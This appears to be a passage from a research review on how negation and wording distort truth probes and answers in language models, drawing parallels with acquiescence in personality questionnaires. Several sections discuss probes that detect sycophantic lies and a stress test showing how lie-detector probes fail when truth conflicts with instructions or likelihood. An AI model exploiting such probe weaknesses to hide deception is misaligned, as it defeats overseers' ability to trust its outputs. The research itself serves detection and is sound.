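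Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, too little to change many answers. The general direction may do worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions did not test. Steering along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference more than steering along the general one, which supports that explanation.

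They also suggest that the general direction may be only a blend of specific ones, with no role of its own in the model. The six-item example had the same ambiguity, since a general factor and two correlated factors described the same data. Steering, which survey researchers cannot do with respondents, can help resolve the ambiguity, but these effects are too small to resolve it yet.

The separation between two kinds of truth can also depend on how developers train a model after pretraining. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70B and 8B models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

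The groups in this study are kinds of truth, so its specific directions are not wording factors. Wording varies in the data, but the study doesn't control for it. Ying and colleagues had another model write true claims and then make them false, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by changing a number or a name. Every "not" added this way made a true claim false, so a probe could score slightly better by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. Using the same staged procedure with claims grouped by wording instead of subject, and with true and false claims in every group, would come much closer to the survey question.

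### A wording factor without respondents

Questionnaire items are also sentences, so a language model can represent them without anyone answering them. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used a model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They embedded the 50 items of a Big Five personality inventory, calculated the similarity of every pair, and factor-analysed the similarities as if they were correlations. Wording is again a property of the columns, and the 4,096 numbers take the place of respondents.

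Three of the five factors corresponded mainly to one trait each. Another factor held ten items from four traits, all reverse-keyed, including "I don't talk a lot", "I am not really interested in others" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". Yanitski and Westbury think these items grouped together because of their negated phrasing as well as their topic. In the answers of 874,434 people, after recoding, every item loaded most strongly on its own trait.

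So something like a wording factor can arise from text alone, without acquiescence, carelessness or a second trait. The grouping was incomplete, since the other eight reverse-keyed items joined other factors, and a few assignments were close calls. The result also comes from one inventory and one choice of five factors. Still, it makes it less surprising to find a separate direction for negated phrasing in a language model's activations, and it gives no reason to think such a direction must concern truth.

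The embeddings also represented opposites poorly. Items that measured the same trait had an average similarity of 0.71 if they were keyed in the same direction. If they were keyed in opposite directions, so that people answer them in opposite ways, the average was 0.58, almost the same as for items about different traits (0.57). The similarities reflected that opposite items differed, but not that they conflicted. Multiplying the embeddings of reverse-keyed items by −1, which seems analogous to recoding answers, lowered the correlation between the similarities and people's recoded answers from 0.43 to 0.14. Recoding an answer reverses only the direction of agreement, while multiplying an embedding by −1 also reverses its topic and everything else that sentences have in common.

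Some researchers avoid wording effects by rewriting negated items. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) had a language model turn "I don't talk a lot" into "I talk a lot" before embedding it, because negation might otherwise separate items that measure the same thing. Like using a questionnaire with only positive items, this removes the wording effect, but it also prevents researchers from studying it.

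Other researchers try to subtract the effect of wording. In *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), similarity based only on shared words reproduced 83% of the contrast between items of the same construct and items of different ones. After the researchers removed what shared words could explain, 63% of the contrast remained. The two figures add up to far more than 100% because items about the same thing tend to use the same words, and there is no unique way to divide that overlap between form and content.

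Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, shows how wording can create structure in scores as well as in texts. The system scores what people say in clinical interviews by its similarity to the items of depression and trauma questionnaires. If the columns of *A* are the item embeddings and Σ is the covariance of the speech embeddings, the covariance of the item scores is

*C* = *A*ᵀ Σ *A*

If speech varies equally in all directions and carries no information about symptoms, then Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and *C* is proportional to *A*ᵀ*A*, the matrix of similarities between the item texts. Two items about sleep will correlate because the same remarks resemble both, even if the two symptoms never occur together. Lin calls this pattern the wording null.

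When probe directions replace item embeddings, the same expression is the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine. Scores from several probes can therefore correlate merely because the probes point in similar directions. This is a good reason to use one fixed probe for a whole table of claims and wordings, so that differences between columns come from the wordings.

The correction that Lin proposes is

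*W* = *M*^(−1/2) *C* *M*^(−1/2) − *I*

where *M* is the matrix of similarities between item texts and *I* is the identity matrix. If wording explains everything, all entries of *W* outside the diagonal are zero. In interviews with 189 people, the uncorrected item scores followed the wording (a correlation of 0.68) more than the pattern in people's own questionnaire answers (0.42), and a second sample of 86 gave 0.63 and 0.36. After the correction, tests with three scoring methods found no reliable agreement with people's answers in either sample.

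That does not prove that only wording was at work, because in simulations with 189 people, the test detected a strong symptom structure 94% of the time but a moderate one only 15% of the time. The correction can also remove real content. One variant used the variation within each person's own speech as the reference instead of the item texts. When that variation contained real symptom changes, the variant removed genuine structure and even reversed its sign. A correction for wording therefore depends on the assumption that the pattern it removes contains no content.

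Lin also reassigned the questionnaire answers to the wrong people. The agreement between the two patterns of item correlations did not change, because reordering people does not affect the correlations among items. The correlation between depression scores from speech and people's own totals fell from 0.54 to between −0.15 and 0.14. Similarly, shuffling the truth labels among the claims in a table of claims and wordings would leave every correlation between columns unchanged. A factor could therefore fit those correlations perfectly and still be unrelated to truth. Testing whether it is related requires comparing its scores with the labels, claim by claim.

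## Wording effects in the representation and in the answer

A person who overlooks a "not" and a person who understands it but ticks the wrong box give the same answer on a questionnaire, so survey researchers can't tell the two errors apart from that answer. With a language model, researchers can record the activations as well as the answer, and so find out whether the wording caused a problem while the model processed the sentence or only when it produced a reply. Some models accurately represent whether a negated statement is true but still answer badly when asked about it.

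### Perfect probes and poor answers

*Represented but misread* compares probes with answers on 748 pairs of negated geographic statements. In one pair, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false. Each prompt asked whether the statement was true or false. The study scored the answer as the log-probability of "True" minus the log-probability of "False". This score shows which statement in a pair the model leaned more towards calling true, even if it would have replied "False" to both.

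The measure of success, d′, comes from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, in units of the spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread,

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion lies. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. With 748 pairs the study capped d′ at 4.54, which stands for a perfect or nearly perfect ordering.

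| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The answers of the OLMo 2 base model correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71, and those of the Apertus base model to about 0.27. Both models favoured "False" for nearly every negated statement. Since half the statements were true, accuracy would have been close to 50% for both models and would have hidden the fact that one leaned the right way and the other the wrong way. A general preference for "False" cannot explain the negative d′, because it lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. Both models ordered the affirmative statements almost perfectly, so the problem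 lay with negation. (The Gemma base models put only about a quarter of their probability or less on the two answer words, which makes their figures less reliable.)

Probes trained on affirmative statements inverted on negated ones in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. Apertus's answers inverted too, which suggests that they followed the truth of the base proposition, but the study did not check this statement by statement. OLMo 2 leaned towards the correct answers on negated statements, so its answers cannot have depended on the affirmative probe's direction alone.

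### What fine-tuning changed

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, improved the answers, raising d′ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and 4.54 in Apertus. To locate the change, the study copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at chosen tokens and layers and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced.

In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's own tokens, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could use these activations correctly, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the negated statement. In Apertus, the same operation never transferred more than 23%, but copying the activations at the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Those tokens contained only the instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". The two models still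 differed in this way when the statement came before the question, so OLMo 2's new encoding did not depend on knowing the task in advance.

The phrase "represented but misread" therefore fits Apertus better than OLMo 2. Even in Apertus, though, fine-tuning changed the activations at the end of the prompt. When a probe trained on affirmative statements was tested on negated ones, its d′ rose from −1.43 before fine-tuning to +3.05 after. In OLMo 2, it rose from −1.28 to +0.69. The truth direction t_G appears to have become stronger than the truth direction t_P at that position. A probe trained on negated statements had a d′ of 4.54 both before and after fine-tuning, so it did not reveal this change.

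The fine-tuning data of both models included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, which may have taught them to use what they already encoded. Labelled examples can have this effect, as an experiment on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text shows. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts raised the d′ of its answers to 2.18 on newspaper articles from another source. On chat messages, the d′ of its answers was −0.58, although a probe could still distinguish AI from human messages about as well as in the base model (1.32, against 1.42). Cues that indicate AI writing in news indicated human writing in chats. A model's answers, like a probe's, can therefore be inverted because it applies a rule learned on other material.

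### Shortcuts, construction and suppression

To judge or complete a negated sentence, a model has to combine "not" with the words it negates. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using 648 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "mammal" is a right continuation and "frog" a wrong one. Six open models preferred the right continuation on more than 90% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the right answer to the negated prompt.

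Even a tiny movement counts towards that 95%, so the figure is weak evidence that the models handle negation properly. Zhou and colleagues got better evidence by restricting attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens. From a chosen layer onward, attention could draw only on the current token and the meaningless token at the start. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69% in all six models. The later attention layers had apparently been promoting words associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", regardless of the negation. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and the gain is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best layer for each model on the same prompts.

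Zhou and colleagues found two ways that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reach the right answer when a prompt contains a negation. In construction, the model builds a representation of the whole negated phrase. Attention carries "not" to the token for the negated concept, and middle layers then pass the combined result to the end of the prompt, where "not gas" promotes words such as "solid". In suppression, the model lowers the probability of words related to the negated concept. Construction contributed more than suppression, and in over 80% of the prompts the middle layers promoted concepts that fit the negated phrase.

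Results were less favourable on a different task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where almost any other city would be correct. Eight models still gave the answer to the ordinary question, such as "Madrid", in 37 to 71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary question correctly. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem is not limited to small open models. Some of these replies may answer the question the user probably meant, since few people would ask the negated one on purpose, so the figures may overstate how often models fail to process "not".

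The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Human acquiescence, by contrast, occurs mainly when people are unsure. The repetition looks more like overlooking the word "not", although the negation usually left some trace. Yoon and colleagues found that when the models did change their answer, some attention heads retrieved the original answer less strongly, others strengthened the category (a city), and particular neurons promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". If the suppression was too weak to overcome a confidently held answer, the model still answered "Madrid".

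Both studies found that models suppress and promote, but their findings differ on what gets promoted, perhaps partly because of the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves only a few alternatives and may well have its own representation, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities, so the model needs some other way to choose. Neither study measured t_G or t_P, and completing a sentence is a different task from judging whether it is true. Still, an association like the one from "amphibian" to "frog" could produce t_P, and here that association affects the output through layers after the model has combined "not" with the concept.

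### A preference for "yes", "no" or inaction

Acquiescence can occur without negation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it with more than 37,000 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

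In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when it was reworded as a yes/no question. They answered "no" 31 to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun also reported more "no" answers to the "disagree" version in four of the five models, and concluded that the models tend to answer "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

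The comparison for the "disagree" version is flawed. A "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option, but the reported increases compare how often the models answered "no" with how often they chose the second option. Braun's counts allow a fairer check. A model with no preference for either word should say "yes" to one of the two opposed questions and "no" to the other, so half its answers across both versions should be "yes".

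| Model (English questions) | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma might be treating "disagree" as "agree", since they mostly answered "yes" to both versions. That cannot explain the result for Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers changed sharply between the two. The prompts also always named "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the first option would produce the same result. Option order could also explain the rise in "no" on the plain questions, because the neutral version always named the first option first. The data show that phrasing changes the answers a great deal, but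 not that models prefer "no".

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used reversed questions to separate a preference for a word from caution about the action being judged. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule gives each case an evidence score between −3 and +3, according to how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. They fitted a curve to each model's answers to find the model's criterion, the score at which it is equally likely to approve or reject the action. The criterion was above zero in 18 of the 21 models for which they could estimate it well, so those 18 models approved less often than the rule required.

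Either a reluctance to act or a preference for the word "No" would produce that result. To separate the two, the researchers also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", for which "No" approves the action. When answers are recoded by whether they approve the action, reluctance raises the criterion on both questions, while a preference for "No" raises it on the original and lowers it on the reversed one. The average of the two criteria measures reluctance, and half their difference measures the preference for "No". For example, criteria of +4 on the original question and −3 on the reversed one would give a reluctance of 0.5 and a preference of 3.5.

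Of the 16 models Dong and colleagues tested this way, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had a preference for "No" of between 3 and 4 and almost no reluctance. The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. The sizes are rough, since a preference of 3 to 4 is at or beyond the end of the evidence scale, and Dong and colleagues advise relying on the sign and rank of a criterion. The method is still sound, and uses the same sum and difference that separates acquiescence from the trait in a balanced questionnaire.

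### Personality tests with reverse-keyed items

Personality questionnaires contain such opposed pairs. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of these recoded items from the average of the positive items. Someone who answers consistently scores about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. A million human respondents averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. When the models answered another inventory in the roles of 100 different characters, none reproduced the five factors found in people, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between positive and reverse-keyed items.

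Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tried to fit a confirmatory factor model to about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. For GPT-3.5, some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the software found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, leaving no variation to analyse. These failures are weaker evidence about personality than they seem, because the factor model also fitted the human sample poorly (a fit index of 0.75) and the respondents were repeated runs of one system, whose differences come largely from random sampling of words. There was little reason to expect such differences to form personality factors.

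Meyer and colleagues avoided that problem by treating 56 models as the respondents. People's average raw answers to positive and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively, but the models' answers correlated positively on all five traits, at 0.61 to 0.81. Bias therefore made up 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% in people.

Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within the inventory. This fits a general preference for part of the scale better than it fits human carelessness, which would push a model towards high numbers on traits it has and low numbers on traits it lacks. A trained habit of pleasing the user does not explain the bias well, because some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. Misread negation does not explain it either, since the correlations changed by at most 0.08 when Meyer and colleagues kept only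 the reverse-keyed items without a negation.

Such a preference can easily look like a reliable personality. Across 29 questionnaires and decision tasks, the more evenly an instrument was split between forward- and reverse-keyed items, the less its items correlated with one another in the models' answers (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). The usual coefficient of consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments keyed almost entirely one way, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait, but it fell to about zero on balanced instruments.

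However, the 81 to 90% figure describes differences between models. If developers had trained all 56 models to have the same traits, the models would vary little in those traits, and bias would account for a large share of the differences even if each model had a stable disposition. But the models' trait scores clustered near the middle of the scale, which does not look like a marked shared profile. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, while size alone made little difference.

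The wording of the prompt around the items also affects the answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 open models five characters to play and varied the rest of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, rephrasing the task instruction or replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. For many items, these irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character did. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

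### A scoring error that looked like acquiescence

Researchers can also create an apparent bias themselves. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared models with 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item survey about work and reported that gpt-5.4-mini agreed more readily than people did, by 1.29 standard deviations of the human answers. In a later audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), they corrected two mistakes and the difference fell to 0.21.

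The data file mistakenly held the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items in recoded form but the models' answers in raw form. On "I usually resist new ideas", the raw averages were close, at 1.86 for humans and 1.97 for the model, but recoding raised the human average to 4.14 and made the two appear to disagree widely.

The other mistake was the index, which subtracted the average of the reverse-keyed items from the average of the positive ones. This calculation is right for recoded answers, which is how Sühr and colleagues used it, but with raw answers it measures nearly the opposite of acquiescence. A respondent who marks 5 on a positive item and 1 on its reversal is consistent but scores 4, while one who marks 5 on both scores 0. Because the human answers were recoded and the model's were not, the index counted the model's consistency as acquiescence. The corrected index averages the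 raw answers to both kinds of item, as Meyer and colleagues' estimate of bias does.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the correction also moved gpt-5.4-mini from first to tenth place in their ranking of how well models imitate the survey's respondents. Such an error is easy to miss because both versions of the calculation give plausible numbers. Braun made a similar error by comparing "no" with the wrong option. Testing the calculations on two simulated respondents, one who agrees with everything and one who answers consistently, would have exposed either error.

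### Reasoning from answers back to activations

Suppose that a model's score for answering "True" to a statement is

score = *g*τ + *hb* + *k*

where τ and *b* are, as before, the truth labels of the statement and its base proposition. The numbers *g* and *h* are the weights of truth and base truth in the answer, and *k* is a general lean towards "True" or "False". For negated statements *b* is −τ, so the score becomes (*g* − *h*)τ + *k*. If *g* is 1, *h* is 2 and *k* is −10, true negated statements score −11 and false ones −9. The model answers "False" to all of them and ranks them backwards, as the Apertus base model tended to do, even though the truth of the statement contributes to every score.

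A long run of identical answers is therefore evidence about *k*, but not about *g* or *h*. An inverted ranking is evidence that base truth, or something that varies with it, affects the answer more than the truth of the statement does. The activations may still contain the truth of the statement, and in Apertus a probe read it without error. If rankings are correct for both polarities and the truth cannot be inferred from surface wording, the activations must contain it at some point, because the model computes its answer from them. A successful probe does not imply correct rankings, since the model may never use the information that the probe reads.

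Even these inferences can't be made for personality tests, because there is no answer key for a model's extraversion and none of the questionnaire studies above recorded activations. The studies show that total scores are a poor guide to a model's dispositions, but the activations could still encode a stable disposition that the answers don't reflect.

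## Tests that separate content from form

An extra dimension that carries content should remain when the wording changes, while one that carries form should appear wherever the same wording does, whatever the subject. Researchers can check both predictions, and they can also alter the model's activations to see whether its answers change. Each of these tests can give the expected result for the wrong reason.

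### Two properties in two wordings

Campbell and Fiske (1959) devised the classic version of this comparison in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two properties by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. Measures of the same property by different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different properties by the same method. If the same-method correlations are higher, the scores mostly reflect the method.

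For a language model, the properties could be truth and sentiment (whether a claim is good or bad news), and the methods could be affirmative and negated wording. The claims should cover all four combinations of the two properties, such as "Aspirin relieves pain" (true, good), "Smoking causes cancer" (true, bad), "Smoking prevents cancer" (false, good) and "Aspirin causes blindness" (false, bad). The researcher scores each claim with and without "not", using one fixed truth probe and one fixed sentiment probe, and then reverses the sign of the negated scores. The correlations in the table are invented.

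| Pair of scores | Probes read content | Wording dominates | Probes miss "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property, same polarity, slightly rephrased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One property, affirmative and negated | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Truth and sentiment, same polarity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Truth and sentiment, different polarity | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The first row gives the reliability of the scores, which Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* says should be high. In the second column, the 0.8 is evidence that the scores track content, and the gap between 0.2 and 0.1 is a slight effect of wording. In the third column, scores for different properties agree better than scores for the same property, which suggests that they track form. The last column shows the pattern that t_P produces. These probes measure the base proposition very consistently but with the wrong sign, so someone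 who checked only whether the agreement was high enough would reject them as measuring nothing stable.

The comparison is misleading if the properties are related in the data. If most of the pleasant claims are also true, truth and sentiment will correlate in every wording. Negation also doesn't fully reverse sentiment. "The film is not terrible" is faint praise, so a good sentiment probe may show weak agreement. A correlation of 0.8 would not distinguish "true" from "widely believed", because adding "not" reverses both.

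Researchers often analyse such tables with factor models that have separate trait and method factors. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often blur the distinction between traits and methods and fail to converge. The paper recommends estimating a factor for each cell from several items, then applying Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between those factors. For probes, this would require several affirmative and several negated wordings of each claim.

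*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar table for language models' answers, with direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods. If a model interprets an idiom well in English but badly in Bengali, the paper treats the English result as an artifact of the language. That goes too far, because the model may know less Bengali, which would be a difference in content.

### The same claim in different words

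Poulis and colleagues changed the text around a statement but not the statement itself. In one version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received only "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and the cue "Answer:" came after it. They trained a probe on each version at every layer. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", the truth directions from the two probes were almost at right angles. However, the directions from four differently worded instructions were very similar.

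The control experiments make this result weaker evidence that truth directions depend on form than it first appears. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the uninstructed ones. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made almost no difference. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright.", followed by the statement and "Answer:", also turned the direction, though less than an instruction did. So the cue is necessary for the large change, and the instruction adds to it. With the cue, the probe reads a token after the statement, where the model is about to reply. Without it, the probe reads the statement's own full stop. The experiment therefore changes where the probe reads as well as the prompt.

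The instructed direction might represent truth, or it might represent that the model is about to answer "yes". Poulis and colleagues never asked whether a statement was incorrect, which would have separated the two. One of their instructions helps a little, because the literal answer to "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" is "yes" for true and false statements alike. The direction found with this instruction still agreed with the others, so it probably doesn't represent the literal reply.

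There is better evidence that the instructed direction carries content. Without an instruction, a probe trained at layer 25 on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities. With an instruction, its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. Nonsense openings did not have this effect.

Two directions can have a cosine near zero and still sort statements in much the same way, as the Mahalanobis cosine in an earlier section showed. On simple and negated facts, for example, the uninstructed probe lost accuracy sharply only in certain layers when tested on instructed activations.

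Noise can lower a cosine too. If the errors in two estimated directions are independent, then approximately

observed cosine = true cosine × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the cosines each direction would have with a fresh estimate of itself from new statements. If both are 0.4, two identical directions will appear to have a cosine of 0.4. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measures this kind of agreement for sentiment directions by repeatedly splitting the topics into random halves. Noise is a poor explanation for the result of Poulis and colleagues, because the instructed directions agreed with one another and the uninstructed direction agreed with the version that lacked "Answer:".

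Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the statements themselves. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a fall in performance could not come from using an old probe on new material. They then compared the AUROC with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model:

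perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

where *N* is the number of tokens and *u*ᵢ is the *i*th one. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

On simple true and false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and very slight in Gemma 3 4B. Translating the statements lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity, so unexpected text does not fully explain the decline.

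Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. But the model may instead have been unable to work out what a garbled sentence claimed, in which case changing the form also removed content. To show that the decline was not limited to facts the model didn't know, they repeated the analysis on exam questions it had answered correctly and found that the decline was about as steep. However, the model had answered those questions in their original wording. Asking it the garbled versions would show whether it still understood them.

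Negation was the exception, changing neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two kinds of activation probe. This seems to contradict the earlier failures on "not". The results differ because Levinstein and Herrmann trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, whereas Haller and colleagues retrained on the negated statements. A probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones only if t_G is longer than t_P, but a retrained probe needs only a long enough t_N. In the Paris example, t_A and t_N both have a length of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, so a retrained probe would separate true from false negated statements as widely as affirmative ones.

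Retraining the probe makes the test too weak to support Haller and colleagues' conclusion that the representations are robust to negation. When every statement is negated, its truth is always the opposite of the base proposition's truth, so a probe can read the base proposition and reverse the sign. The AUROC would stay the same even if the model had ignored "not" completely. Their third method had the model itself judge each statement correct or incorrect, and its AUROC did fall on negated statements. This fits the pattern in the previous section, where models encoded the facts but gave poor answers about negated sentences.

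### When truth and other cues disagree

True answers are usually also likely and consistent with the model's instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three test sets in which the false answer is instead the one that is likely or follows the instructions. In the first, for example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. In the second, a false answer agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In the third, a false answer is more likely than the true one.

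Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on three sets, and each failed on at least one. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. A score that still follows truth in such a test suggests that the probe responds to content, while an inverted score suggests that it responds to the rival cue. But the test can introduce a second rival cue along with the first. To make false answers likely, the researchers showed the model examples with false answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. This made the false answer both more likely and closer to what the prompt asked for, so a failure on this set could have either cause.

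The same approach could help determine what t_P encodes. The test would need many false claims that contain closely associated names, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and that the model can correctly reject. If t_P groups these claims with true ones, it tracks association, and if it groups them with false ones, it is closer to base truth.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) added "True" or "False" to a model's own answer to a quiz question and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. The training data had equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer with "True" or "False", so neither the added word nor anything about the answer alone, such as its length, could predict the label.

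On two other sets of questions, these probes outperformed conventional ones in five of six comparisons. On one set, the largest gain was from 0.65 to 0.74, with Gemma-2-2b. Conventional probes did better on the original quiz questions for two of the three models, which would be expected if they relied on cues specific to those questions. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

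Bhandari and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes mostly beat linear ones, and concluded that a single direction misses some of the information about correctness. This conclusion is doubtful because their label, whether the added word is right, is an exclusive-or of that word and the answer's correctness. A linear probe can predict the label only if the model has already combined the two, but a nonlinear probe can combine them itself. Nonlinear probes could therefore do better even if the answer's correctness lies along one direction.

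### Changing the activations

A probe's score cannot show whether a model uses the direction the probe finds. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model does in two steps. First, they gave LLaMA-2-13B two prompts that differed in one word, "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". They copied activations from the first prompt into the second, one token and one layer at a time. Copying affected the answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent whether the statement was true.

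The second step was the experiment described earlier, which shifted these activations while the model judged Spanish translations. Directions from fitted (logistic) probes changed the model's judgments much less than differences of averages did, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The table shows how strongly each direction made false statements look true to the model, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect).

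| Training statements | Fitted probe | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Affirmative and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model's output. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made the probes more accurate on these statements but weakened the intervention's effect, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. This result did not recur in the 70B model.

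Does influence on the answer prove that a direction carries content? I̶t̶ ̶d̶o̶e̶s̶ ̶n̶o̶t̶.

Pushing activations along a direction that represents a feature of the wording can also change the model's answers. If a push made the model treat "Paris is in France" as though it contained "not", the answer would become "false", although the direction held no information about Paris. The pattern of changes across different statements distinguishes the kinds of direction, and the table gives the pattern each kind should produce.

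| Direction of the push | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | towards "true" | towards "true" |
| Truth of the base proposition, with "not" applied later | towards "true" | towards "false" |
| Presence of "not" | answer reverses | little change |
| The answer word "true" | towards "true" | towards "true" |

Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative statements, for which three of the four rows predict the same result. Negated statements would distinguish the second row from the others. To tell the first row from the last, researchers have to change what the answer words mean.

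*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this by assigning the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be the push's effects on the preference for label 0 over label 1 under the two assignments. Then

*S* = (*g*₀ − *g*₁)/2 and *T* = (*g*₀ + *g*₁)/2

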